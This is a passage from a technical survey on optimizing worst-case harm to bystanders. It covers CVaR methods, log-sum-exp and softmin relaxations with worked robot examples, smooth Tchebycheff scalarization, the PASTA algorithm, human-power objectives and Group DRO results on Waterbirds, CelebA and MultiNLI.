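Luo and Delage's own method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail, where a quantile is the return that a given fraction of episodes fall below. Quantiles have a form of Bellman equation, so the agent can learn about them from every step of every episode. The method adds a quantile gradient to the standard CVaR gradient.

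Luo and Delage tested the new method on a maze, a lunar lander and a balancing pendulum, using only 20 episodes per update. In the maze, α was 0.1, so the standard method learned from just two of those episodes and failed to find a reasonable policy. Return capping found the safe path in only some runs, while the new method found it reliably. On the lander, only the new method came close to always landing on the safe side. They have not proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point, but reducing its weight to zero during training gives the method the same convergence properties as standard CVaR training.

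## What do softmin and log-sum-exp relaxations fix, and what do they cost?

A designer can avoid the kinks in the worst-case harm term by training on a smooth approximation, usually log-sum-exp. This approximation gives every bystander some weight in every update and shifts that weight gradually when someone else becomes worst off. However, the agent then minimizes a slightly different objective, and the more closely this objective follows the maximum, the smaller the gradient steps have to be.

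### How close the relaxation stays to the maximum

For n bystanders, the relaxation is

L_μ(h) = μ log Σ_i exp(h_i/μ)

where log is the natural logarithm and the temperature μ is a positive number in the same units as harm. Let m be the largest harm. The sum includes the term exp(m/μ), and none of its n terms is larger, so it lies between exp(m/μ) and n · exp(m/μ). Taking logarithms and multiplying by μ gives

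max_i h_i ≤ L_μ(h) ≤ max_i h_i + μ log n

The relaxation is closest to the maximum when one bystander is harmed far more than the others. It reaches the upper bound when all harms are equal. For the delivery robot at θ = 0.25, both harms are 0.75, so a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.75 + 0.1 log 2, or about 0.819.

The same bounds limit how much the worst-case harm can increase when the designer minimizes L_μ instead of the hard maximum. The policy that minimizes L_μ has a worst-case harm no larger than its value of L_μ. That value is no larger than L_μ for the policy that minimizes the hard maximum, and L_μ for that policy exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case harm by at most μ log n. The increase is therefore at most 2.3μ with ten bystanders and 6.9μ with a thousand.

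For n returns R_i, the corresponding function is softmin, −μ log Σ_i exp(−R_i/μ). It is never greater than the smallest return and is at most μ log n below it.

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study a version that averages the exponentials instead of adding them:

(1/t) log( (1/n) Σ_i exp(t · h_i) )

With t = 1/μ, this is L_μ minus the constant μ log n, so it has the same gradient. It approaches the largest loss as t grows and the average loss as t approaches zero. Negative values of t reduce the influence of the largest losses. This can help when those losses come from faulty data, but when the losses are harms to bystanders, it would make the agent give the least weight to whoever suffers most.

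### An average of everyone's gradients

Differentiating the relaxation gives

∇L_μ = Σ_i w_i · ∇h_i, with w_i = exp(h_i/μ) / Σ_j exp(h_j/μ)

These are softmax weights. A bystander whose harm is μ below that of the worst-off bystander gets 37% as much weight, and one whose harm is 5μ below gets less than 1% as much. The agent can estimate the harms, calculate the weights and then run an ordinary policy-gradient update with Σ_i w_i · c_i as the penalty for each step. Lin and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods such as MGDA, which compute a separate gradient for each objective and solve a quadratic program at every step.

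The same weights solve a maximization with a bonus for spreading weight:

L_μ(h) = max over w of [ Σ_i w_i · h_i + μ · H(w) ], with H(w) = −Σ_i w_i log w_i

H is the entropy of the weights. At the maximum, h_i − μ log w_i must be the same for every bystander, because otherwise shifting a little weight toward the bystander with the higher value would increase the total. The weights w_i are therefore proportional to exp(h_i/μ). Since entropy lies between 0 and log n, the bonus μH is at most μ log n, which is the gap between the bounds. This bonus applies to the entropy of the weights, whereas Park and colleagues used one for the entropy of the policy.

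With gradual weights, the cautious robot no longer gets stuck near its kink. If the step size is small enough, θ settles where the weights are 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B, because the two slopes in θ cancel there. Every later update then raises the caution c, which lowers both harms.

The relaxation also gives the agent a reason to prevent avoidable harm to people who are not worst off. Harms of 1 and 0.2 have the same maximum as harms of 1 and 0.9, but with μ = 0.1 the relaxation is 1.000 for the first pair and 1.031 for the second. Lin and colleagues prove that if every objective in their weighted version has a positive coefficient, no alternative to the relaxation's best solution is better for someone and worse for nobody. But the incentive shrinks quickly as a person's harm falls several μ below the largest.

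When there are many bystanders, these relaxations can favor the group over the worst-off person. Suppose one person suffers a harm of 1 and 100 others suffer 0.6 each. With μ = 0.1, each of the 100 has less than 2% of that person's weight, but together they have about 65% of the total. The agent may then increase the worst-off person's harm to reduce the others' harm, which the hard maximum would never allow.

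### Why the softmax-weighted average is a different objective

It is tempting to use the softmax weights directly and minimize the weighted average harm, S = Σ_i w_i · h_i. This also approaches the maximum as μ goes to zero. But if the agent differentiates the weights along with the harms, the derivative of S with respect to h_i is

w_i · (1 + (h_i − S)/μ)

which is negative for any bystander whose harm is more than μ below S. The agent can then improve its objective by harming that bystander. With harms of 0.6 and 0.8 and μ = 0.1, S is 0.7762. Raising the smaller harm to 0.61 shifts weight toward it and lowers S to 0.7753, although one person is worse off and nobody is better off. The log-sum-exp relaxation can't reward harm in this way, because its derivative with respect to h_i is w_i, which is always positive.

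Wang and Zou avoided the softmax average for another reason. Their algorithm repeatedly applies a form of the Bellman equation, and it is guaranteed to converge if each application shrinks the gap between any two value estimates by at least a fixed factor. The softmax average can break this property, which log-sum-exp preserves.

The term "softmax" often causes confusion because some authors use it for the log-sum-exp function, while others use it only for the weights or for the average.

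### The delivery robot at a temperature of 0.1

The robot's slope is 4w_A − 1, so the relaxation has its minimum where the weight on A is 0.25. The weights have that ratio when h_A is μ log 3 below h_B, which gives

θ = (1 − μ log 3) / 4

With μ = 0.1, the robot settles at θ ≈ 0.2225, where the worst-case harm is 0.7775. This exceeds the best possible value, 0.75, by 0.0275, which is less than half of the 0.069 that the general bound allows.

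Whether the robot reaches this point depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Li and colleagues derive the general formula. For a single parameter with slopes g_i, it is

(1/μ) · Σ_i w_i (g_i − ḡ)² + Σ_i w_i · h_i″

where ḡ is the weighted average slope and h_i″ is the curvature of each harm. The first term grows when bystanders' slopes disagree and when the temperature falls. The robot's harms are straight lines, so only this term remains. At the minimum it is (0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1)/μ = 3/μ, or 30.

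Near a minimum with curvature C, a gradient step of size α multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − αC. With α = 0.1 the factor is −2, so each update overshoots and lands about twice as far away on the other side. θ never settles and keeps jumping irregularly between about 0.13 and 0.26. With α = 0.05 the factor is −0.5. Starting from θ = 0, the robot reaches 0.225 on its fifth update, and the distance to the minimum then roughly halves with each update. Under the hard maximum, the same step size would have kept the robot in a cycle with an average worst-case harm of 0.825.

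| Temperature (μ) | θ where the robot settles | Worst-case harm | Curvature there | Step size must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.887 | 6 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.2225 | 0.7775 | 30 | 0.067 |
| 0.01 | 0.247 | 0.753 | 300 | 0.0067 |

When the temperature μ is above about 0.91, the formula for θ gives a negative value. The robot then sends every delivery past B, just as it would if it minimized total harm. At low temperatures, the limit on the step size is proportional to μ, so a designer who lowers μ tenfold has to shrink the steps tenfold. If the step size stays at 0.05, the swings return once μ falls below 0.075.

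Li and colleagues prove that, for smooth, strongly convex losses in general, the largest curvature grows in proportion to t = 1/μ. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), an earlier paper on the same method, shows training converging more slowly on a toy problem as t increases.

### Why smoothing alone does not improve the rate

Suppose the designer wants a worst-case harm within ε of the lowest achievable. They can choose the temperature μ so that the relaxation adds at most ε/2 of error, then minimize the relaxation to within another ε/2. This makes μ proportional to ε, so the largest curvature C is proportional to 1/ε. Plain gradient descent is guaranteed to reach this accuracy within about CR²/ε steps, where R is the initial distance to the solution. This bound is therefore proportional to 1/ε², the same order as for the subgradient method on the hard maximum.

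The 1/ε rate requires acceleration as well. Yurii Nesterov's accelerated method uses a form of momentum, calculating each gradient at a point slightly ahead in the direction of the last move. The number of steps is then proportional to √(C/ε), where C is the curvature. Because smoothing makes C proportional to 1/ε, the number of steps is proportional to 1/ε. Nesterov combined acceleration with smoothing in 2005. Samakhoana and Grimmer set out the argument for any maximum of convex functions with bounded slopes and curvatures in *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (2025).

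The following guarantees are for the robot starting at θ = 1:

| Allowed error (ε) | Subgradient method, hard maximum | Plain gradient descent, relaxation | Accelerated method, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50,625 | about 31,000 | about 350 |
| 0.001 | 5,062,500 | about 3.1 million | about 3,500 |

Plain gradient descent often converges much faster than its guarantee. For ε = 0.01, the robot needs only about 140 steps, because the slope stays close to 3 until the robot is near the solution. But the smoothing doesn't guarantee this speed. Lin and colleagues state the 1/ε rate for their relaxation, although their argument relies on faster methods than the plain gradient steps in their algorithm.

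Replacing log-sum-exp with another equally smooth function could reduce the μ log n gap only slightly. Samakhoana and Grimmer consider all convex functions whose weights change no faster than those of log-sum-exp, comparing the total change in the weights with the largest change in any one harm. They prove that, for many bystanders, any such function that never falls below the maximum must exceed it somewhere by at least about 0.81 μ log n. For two bystanders, the smallest possible gap is 0.5μ, compared with 0.69μ for log-sum-exp. If both changes are instead measured by Euclidean distance, some smooth functions have a gap that does not grow with n.

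Like the step counts for subgradient methods, these rates don't carry over to a neural-network policy trained on sampled episodes.

### Smoothed robust policy gradients

Wang and Zou take the maximum over what the environment might do. They used the relaxation to prove a convergence rate, but had not proved one for the hard maximum. Their sharpness parameter σ corresponds to 1/μ.

To come within a small multiple of ε of the best policy, they set σ proportional to 1/ε, which makes the largest curvature proportional to 1/ε too. Their bound on the number of policy updates is therefore proportional to 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for policy gradients without the robustness requirement. When the agent has to learn values from samples, their bound on the total number of samples is proportional to 1/ε⁷, so reducing the error tenfold could require ten million times as much data.

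Wang and Zou tested several values of the smoothing parameter σ on a randomly generated problem with 12 states and 6 actions. With σ = 1, the learned policy performed poorly because the relaxation was too far from the maximum. As σ increased, training behaved more like training on the hard maximum. Smoothing let them prove a convergence rate, but this experiment doesn't show that it led to better policies.

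### Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization

Lin and colleagues developed the relaxation for problems with several competing objectives. Tchebycheff scalarization, the method they smoothed, minimizes the largest weighted gap between each objective f_i and an ideal value z_i. Their version is

μ log Σ_i exp( λ_i (f_i − z_i) / μ )

where λ_i is a preference coefficient. If all coefficients equal 1 and all ideal values are zero, this is the log-sum-exp relaxation of harm.

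Their clearest comparison with the hard maximum comes from training one network on several tasks. They measured the average improvement over networks trained on one task each:

| Dataset | Equal weights | Hard maximum | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 (three tasks on indoor images) | +0.9% | −5.7% | +8.5% |
| Office-31 (image classification in three settings) | −0.6% | −0.7% | +1.5% |
| QM9 (eleven properties of molecules) | −146% | −252% | −58% |

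The relaxation did better than both alternatives on all three datasets and took about as long per run as equal weights. The best competing method on NYUv2 and QM9 did slightly better, but on QM9 it took more than four times as long. These figures are averages over tasks, so they show that smoothing makes a maximum easier to train on, but not how much it helps the worst task.

Lin and colleagues also tried four temperatures on five engineering design problems, such as a disk brake and a rocket injector. Each network had to learn a range of tradeoffs between objectives. The relaxation came closer to the best achievable tradeoffs than the hard maximum did in 19 of the 20 combinations of problem and temperature, all except the rocket injector at a temperature of μ = 1. The best temperature was 0.5 for two problems, 0.1 for two others and 0.01 for the rocket injector. All this work was on deterministic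 problems, and they list noisy ones as future work.

### Adjusting the temperature to gradient conflict

A fixed temperature is harder to choose in reinforcement learning, because the agent's experience changes along with its policy. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, propose an algorithm called PASTA that adjusts μ during training. Its default schedule lowers μ steadily from 10 to 0.05. The algorithm also measures the conflict ratio, which is the share of pairs of objectives whose gradients point in opposing directions. If this ratio κ exceeds a threshold of 0.4, PASTA raises the target temperature by a fraction

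(κ − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4)

of the distance between the scheduled value and a maximum. A conflict ratio of 0.7 therefore moves the target halfway to the maximum. At each iteration, μ moves 5% of the way to its target, so a brief conflict has only a limited effect.

PASTA uses the softmax weights to train the critic, the network that estimates future returns. The critic has a separate output for each objective, and errors count most on the objectives that are furthest behind. PASTA combines the softmax weights (85%) with equal weights (15%) so that the critic doesn't lose accuracy on objectives that are currently doing well.

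PASTA updates the policy with PCGrad, a projection technique that calculates a gradient for each objective, removes the part that opposes another objective's gradient, and adds up the results. This update does not use the softmax weights, so the policy does not follow the gradient of a softmin. The relaxation influences the policy only through the critic's estimates.

The main test was a ground robot that had to find objects, avoid exposing itself and explore its surroundings. Murillo-González and colleagues trained it in simulation with eight sets of preferences and five random seeds, and also ran it outdoors. They scored each method by hypervolume, which measures how large a range of outcomes a solution matches or beats when every return is on a scale from 0 to 1:

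| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Hard maximum | 0.122 |
| Relaxation, μ = 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Relaxation, μ = 0.1 | 0.140 |
| Relaxation, μ = 1 | 0.187 |
| Relaxation, μ = 10 | 0.200 |
| Weighted sum | 0.199 |
| PASTA | 0.291 |

Among the fixed temperatures, results improved as the objective moved away from the maximum, but even the softest version only matched a plain weighted sum. PASTA did much better than all of them. It also had the higher hypervolume overall on four simulated walking and running tasks and two small-quadrotor tasks, with the same settings throughout.

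Most of PASTA's advantage came from components other than its adaptive temperature, as Murillo-González and colleagues found by removing parts one at a time. Without PCGrad, the score fell to 0.187, below that of the weighted sum. Without the softmax weights in the critic, it was 0.264. Fixing the temperature μ at 5 gave 0.290, almost the same as the full algorithm, although this temperature did very badly for some preferences. Removing the conflict signal but keeping the schedule gave 0.295, while removing the schedule gave 0.273. Lowering μ on a schedule therefore mattered more than responding to conflict, and Murillo-González and colleagues describe the conflict signal as auxiliary.

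The weights may not need to be very sharp either. When the critic's weights were 80% equal and only 20% softmax, PASTA again scored 0.291. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little, since the standard deviations were about as large. Hypervolume measures performance on all objectives together, so none of these scores shows performance on the worst objective.

### Choosing a temperature when harms change scale

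The weights depend only on the differences between harms divided by the temperature μ, so adding the same amount to every harm leaves them unchanged, but rescaling the harms has the same effect as changing μ. With harms of 0.6 and 0.8 and μ = 0.1, the less harmed bystander gets 12% of the weight. If longer episodes raise the harms to 6 and 8, the same μ gives that bystander about two billionths of the weight, and the relaxation is effectively a hard maximum. *Few for Many* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions 0.1 as an example of a small μ, but such a recommendation makes sense only for objectives on a known scale.

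A designer who knows the scale of the harms can start by deciding how much excess worst-case harm to accept. To keep that excess below 0.05 with ten bystanders, μ should be at most 0.05/log 10, or about 0.022. But μ also has to be large compared with the noise in the harm estimates.

PASTA handles changing scales by rescaling each return to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values seen so far in training. This works poorly if an early policy causes an extreme result. Suppose early accidents make each bystander's recorded harm range from 0 to 100, while current harms are 0.6 and 0.8. After rescaling, the difference is only 0.002, and even μ = 0.05 gives the two bystanders nearly equal weights. A range based on recent policies would avoid this but would change the objective during training. Rescaling each bystander separately can also change who counts as worst off.

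Annealing starts with a high temperature μ and lowers it, so the agent can take large steps early and approach the maximum later. In theory, this can reduce the number of steps below 1/ε on problems with a sharp minimum. Lin and colleagues saw no clear improvement in practice and kept μ fixed, but in PASTA the runs with a falling temperature did somewhat better. If μ falls, the step size has to fall with it, or the swings come back late in training, just before the designer deploys the final policy.

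### Overflow and missing terms

A low temperature can also cause numerical errors. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, exp(x) is too large to represent when x is above about 88. A harm of 0.9 at μ = 0.01 requires exp(90). If all harms are strongly negative, as when returns are positive, every exponential can round to zero, which makes the logarithm undefined. *TwinTURBO* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning neural networks, warns that such errors can make a network impossible to train.

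The remedy is to subtract the largest harm m before taking exponentials:

L_μ(h) = m + μ log Σ_i exp((h_i − m)/μ)

This is exactly the same function, as *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) notes for the case μ = 1. The largest term is now exp(0) = 1, so the sum lies between 1 and n.

The sum causes a different problem if there are too many bystanders for the agent to estimate harm to more than a sample of them at each update. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of an ordinary sum, but *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) points out that sampling the terms of a log-sum-exp generally biases its gradient. The paper proposes a close approximation that puts the average outside the logarithm, so that updates based on a sample work again, and that also avoids overflow.

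### Objectives that are meant to stay soft

Some designers don't treat the soft objective as a stand-in for a maximum. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI system that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. They measure a person's power in bits, so someone who can reliably choose between two outcomes has one bit, and someone with four such options has two. In each state, the system's reward is

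−( Σ_i 2^(−ξ · W_i) )^η

where W_i is person i's power. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the system favours people with little power, and a value of η above 1 discourages it from trading power now against power later.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), they use a logarithmic form to combine the power I_i of different people:

P = −log₂ Σ_i 2^(−ξ · I_i)

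If harm is the negative of power, this is −ξ times the log-sum-exp relaxation with μ = 1/(ξ log 2). For ξ = 1, the value in their 2025 paper, the temperature is about 1.44 bits. A person with one bit more power than the least powerful person still gets half that person's weight, so the system gets a learning signal from almost everyone.

Heitzig and Potham derive the exponential form from axioms. One requires total power to rise whenever any individual's power rises, which rules out the hard minimum. Another requires that discounting everyone's abilities equally not change which of two situations is better. Such discounting subtracts the same number of bits from each person's power, which leaves log-sum-exp rankings unchanged.

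The parameter ξ also limits when the system will sacrifice one person for others. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain in power for k others who start with one bit each can offset taking away one person's last bit. With ξ = 1, this protects a person against gains to one other person, but the system would still accept the loss if it could raise two others from one bit to more than two bits each. Protecting someone against gains to 1,000 others requires ξ to be about 10, which lowers the temperature to 0.14 bits, whereas a hard minimum would protect them against gains to any number of others.

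Because the 2025 objective combines people's power in each state before adding up over time, an ordinary Bellman equation applies to it when people's behaviour and the estimates of their power are fixed. Its drawback, shared by all objectives of this type, is that it rewards an even distribution of power at each moment rather than an even distribution of each person's long-run average. In all five runs of the 2025 paper's learning experiment, a robot in a small gridworld learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way. But there was only one person, so the experiment could not test how the system divides power between people, and the 2026 paper leaves empirical tests to later work.

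## What did worst-group training of supervised models teach?

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) still aims to minimize the hard maximum, but it changes the weights on groups only a little at each step. It was developed for supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels from a fixed set of examples. Groups of examples correspond to bystanders, and each group's average loss corresponds to harm. Many teams have tested it on the same datasets, so there is more evidence about it than about worst-case training of agents.

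### Groups built around a misleading clue

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, wanted to stop models from relying on spurious correlations, which are clues that usually predict the label but sometimes don't. They used three datasets:

- In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
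- In CelebA, the model has to tell blond from dark hair in photos of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often signal a contradiction. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contain such a word although the second sentence follows from the first.

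Each combination of label and clue forms a group, so the image datasets have four groups each and MultiNLI has six. A model that relies on the clue does well on average but badly on the smallest groups. Group DRO minimizes the highest average loss among the groups. Training requires the group of every example, but the finished model can make predictions without it.

### The algorithm, step by step

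Every group g has a weight w_g, and all weights start out equal. Each training step has four parts:

1. Choose a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η · ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that example and η is the step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the model's parameters θ by −α · w_g · ∇ℓ, where α is the step size for the model.

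Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, η is 0.1, and the loss on an example from the first group is 0.9. The first group's weight rises to 0.547, and dividing both weights by their new sum gives 0.522 and 0.478.

Over many steps, Group DRO makes each group's weight proportional to the exponential of η times the total loss on the examples drawn from that group. The softmax weights of the log-sum-exp relaxation depend only on current losses. If one of two groups always has a loss 0.2 higher than the other, the relaxation with μ = 0.1 gives the higher-loss group 88% of the weight from the start. Group DRO with η = 0.1 takes about 200 steps to reach 88%, but the weight then keeps rising toward 100%, so Group DRO still optimizes the hard maximum.

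An earlier algorithm for the same objective picked the group with the highest average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings, and it had no convergence guarantee. When the weights change gradually, one unusual example changes the next update only slightly. Sampling noise also causes less trouble because the weighted loss is linear in the group losses. With m groups, the algorithm can estimate all the group losses from a single example by using m times its loss for the group it came from and zero for the others. These estimates are very noisy but correct on average, whereas the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. The method with gradual weights adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

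For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average of the parameters over T steps. The expected amount by which its worst-group loss exceeds the best possible value is at most

2m √( 10 (R²G² + B² log m) / T )

where R limits the size of the parameters, G the length of the gradients and B the loss. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the same rate as for the subgradient method. Keeping it the same with twice as many groups takes more than four times as many steps. For the delivery robot, R is 1 and both G and B are 3, so guaranteeing an expected error of 0.01 would take about 24 million steps. The subgradient method needed 50,625, but it used exact harms and slopes.

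Like other average-iterate guarantees, this one doesn't cover the final parameters. It also doesn't apply to neural networks, whose losses aren't convex in their parameters.

Recent work still uses this algorithm with small changes. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how safety filters for image generators treat different dialects, applies the same weight update to 12 groups with η = 0.01 and draws equally from every group on average. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) starts training with equal weights and later switches to the exponential update. The paper's stated reason is that Group DRO is very sensitive early in training to the random starting point and to noisy examples from small groups.

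### Why training to convergence gained so little

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned standard pretrained networks with ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss, and with Group DRO. The accuracy on the worst group of new examples was:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
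| Ordinary, strong penalty on parameters | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on parameters | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

When training ran to convergence, Group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. The networks had reached at least 99% training accuracy even on the worst group. A large network can memorize a few dozen waterbirds on land and still rely on the background when it classifies new images. Once the loss is near zero in every group, the gradients almost vanish, and the update multiplies each group's weight by about exp(0) = 1.

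Regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, changed the results. One form adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from its usual value of 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. The other form is early stopping, which here meant one pass through the image datasets and three through MultiNLI. The networks could no longer fit every example, so the objective determined which groups had the errors. Group DRO was more accurate on the small groups than ordinary training was. With early stopping, its average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower. Of the two forms, only early stopping helped on MultiNLI.

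Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why the example weights stop affecting the trained model. Their simplest case is a linear model with a squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each example's gradient points along its input vector, and weighting the example changes only the gradient's size. Training can therefore change the parameters only by a linear combination of the input vectors. If these vectors are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the examples, so any weighting that drives the training loss to zero produces the same model as ordinary training.

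Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with six images of handwritten digits, on which ordinary training, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also extended the proof to very wide neural networks, provided that every example's weight settles at a positive value. A penalty on the parameters helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The result for networks holds in the limit of infinite width and training time, so it doesn't rule out a gain like the one on Waterbirds.

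### Extra attention for small groups

Even with regularization, small groups did worse on new examples than on training examples. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and by only 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an adjustment to each group's loss:

(average training loss of group g) + C/√n_g

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the designer chooses. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 images in the largest group. It has no gradient of its own, but it makes the small group look worse off, so the algorithm gives that group more weight. In ordinary training it would just add a constant to the total loss and change nothing.

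The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. At C = 4 the adjustment was too strong and helped small groups while hurting larger ones.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are chosen. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, lower than the 86.7% with the correct groups but far above the 37.8% with ordinary training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that some other groupings reduced worst-group accuracy below the baseline, both for Group DRO and for a method that resamples the data.

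### When fixed weights can and cannot replace learned ones

The obvious alternative is to give small groups a larger, fixed weight. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by sampling every group equally often. After tuning, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, below ordinary training (66.4%) and Group DRO (77.7%). Equal sampling seemed to overemphasize the rarest group at the expense of the others.

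For convex losses, there is always a set of fixed weights for which the worst-group solution minimizes the weighted loss, though other solutions may too. The balancing weights are such a set for the delivery robot. But a designer can't find such weights without first solving the worst-case problem.

For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimizing any fixed weighted sum gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. The same can happen to the robot if the first deliveries past a bystander do more harm than later ones. Suppose that sending a share s of deliveries past someone does 2s − s² units of harm, so that

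h_A = 2θ − θ² and h_B = 1 − θ²

An even split gives each bystander a harm of 0.75. But for any fixed weights, the weighted harm curves downward as a function of θ, so its minimum is at θ = 0 or θ = 1, where one bystander suffers a harm of 1. The worst-case harm term falls toward the even split from both sides, so small gradient descent steps on it lead there from any θ strictly between 0 and 1.

This example assumes that the robot has to commit to one value of θ. If it instead tosses a coin each day to decide whether to send everything past A or everything past B, each bystander's expected harm is only 0.5. With equal fixed weights, this mixture minimizes the weighted harm, but so does always passing A.

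### How well simple balancing works

Fixed weights may fail in theory, but they often work well on the standard datasets. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared Group DRO with two simpler methods. Equal sampling draws equally often from every group, as in the earlier experiment. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one, and then trains normally. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, including CivilComments, which asks models to recognize toxic online comments. Worst-group accuracy was:

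| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Among the methods that used group labels in training, the only statistically significant difference was on MultiNLI. Subsampling was seven times faster to train than Group DRO. On Waterbirds, subsampling left only 224 training images but had the highest score. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmarks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the additional data.

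Group DRO may have performed best on MultiNLI because the misleading words occur in only a small part of the dataset. Subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, so it discards a great deal of useful information to remove a fairly weak clue. Group DRO can reduce the model's reliance on that clue without giving up so much data.

Subsampling also depends less on regularization. With a weak penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for equal sampling. This agrees with the theory of Zhai and colleagues, which covers only examples whose weights stay positive. Subsampling gives most examples a weight of zero, so the model fits a different dataset.

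Careful tuning made a large difference even for ordinary training. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 79.7% in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments but only 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, which searched fewer settings. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping time by worst-group accuracy on held-out validation examples. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for Group DRO and 15.6 for ordinary training. Group labels were therefore more useful for choosing a model than for training it.

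### Newer and harder comparisons

On the original benchmarks, the leading methods now perform about equally well. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA for Group DRO. The best results among nine other methods were 90.8% and 91.0%. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026), Shen, Lin and Wang skip this kind of test because existing methods perform similarly and more tuning brings no improvement.

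Larger differences appear when the rare groups are tiny. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran nine tests on image datasets. In eight of them, each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. They started from networks that had already learned the misleading clue and compared Group DRO with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on a balanced subset. Average worst-group accuracy was 22% before correction, 36% with DFR and 48% with Group DRO. Group DRO did better than DFR in seven of the nine tests.

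The comparison put both methods at a disadvantage. DFR normally uses data that the network hasn't trained on, and Group DRO normally trains a model from the beginning. In seven tests, the starting network already classified every training image correctly. Having only two validation images per group also makes it hard to choose a good model, since a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

The best average, 63%, came from a method that creates new examples. It alters images until the network's prediction changes, has an expert judge whether the correct label has also changed, and adds the images the network got wrong to the training data. In these tests, a model trained on balanced data took the expert's place, so this method had help that the others lacked. Still, the result suggests that adding new examples from a rare group can help more than giving extra weight to a handful of old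 ones.

Group DRO can also perform poorly when a rare group changes after training. In a modified CelebA test from the 2025 paper, blond men never wore glasses in the training images and always wore them in the test images. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was only 59.8%, compared with 72.1% for the paper's method, which also protects against small changes within each group. On their version of the test, Shen and colleagues measured 59.2% for Group DRO and 82.8% for their method, which uses the worst-group loss on validation data to learn part of the network and how unequal the weights may become.

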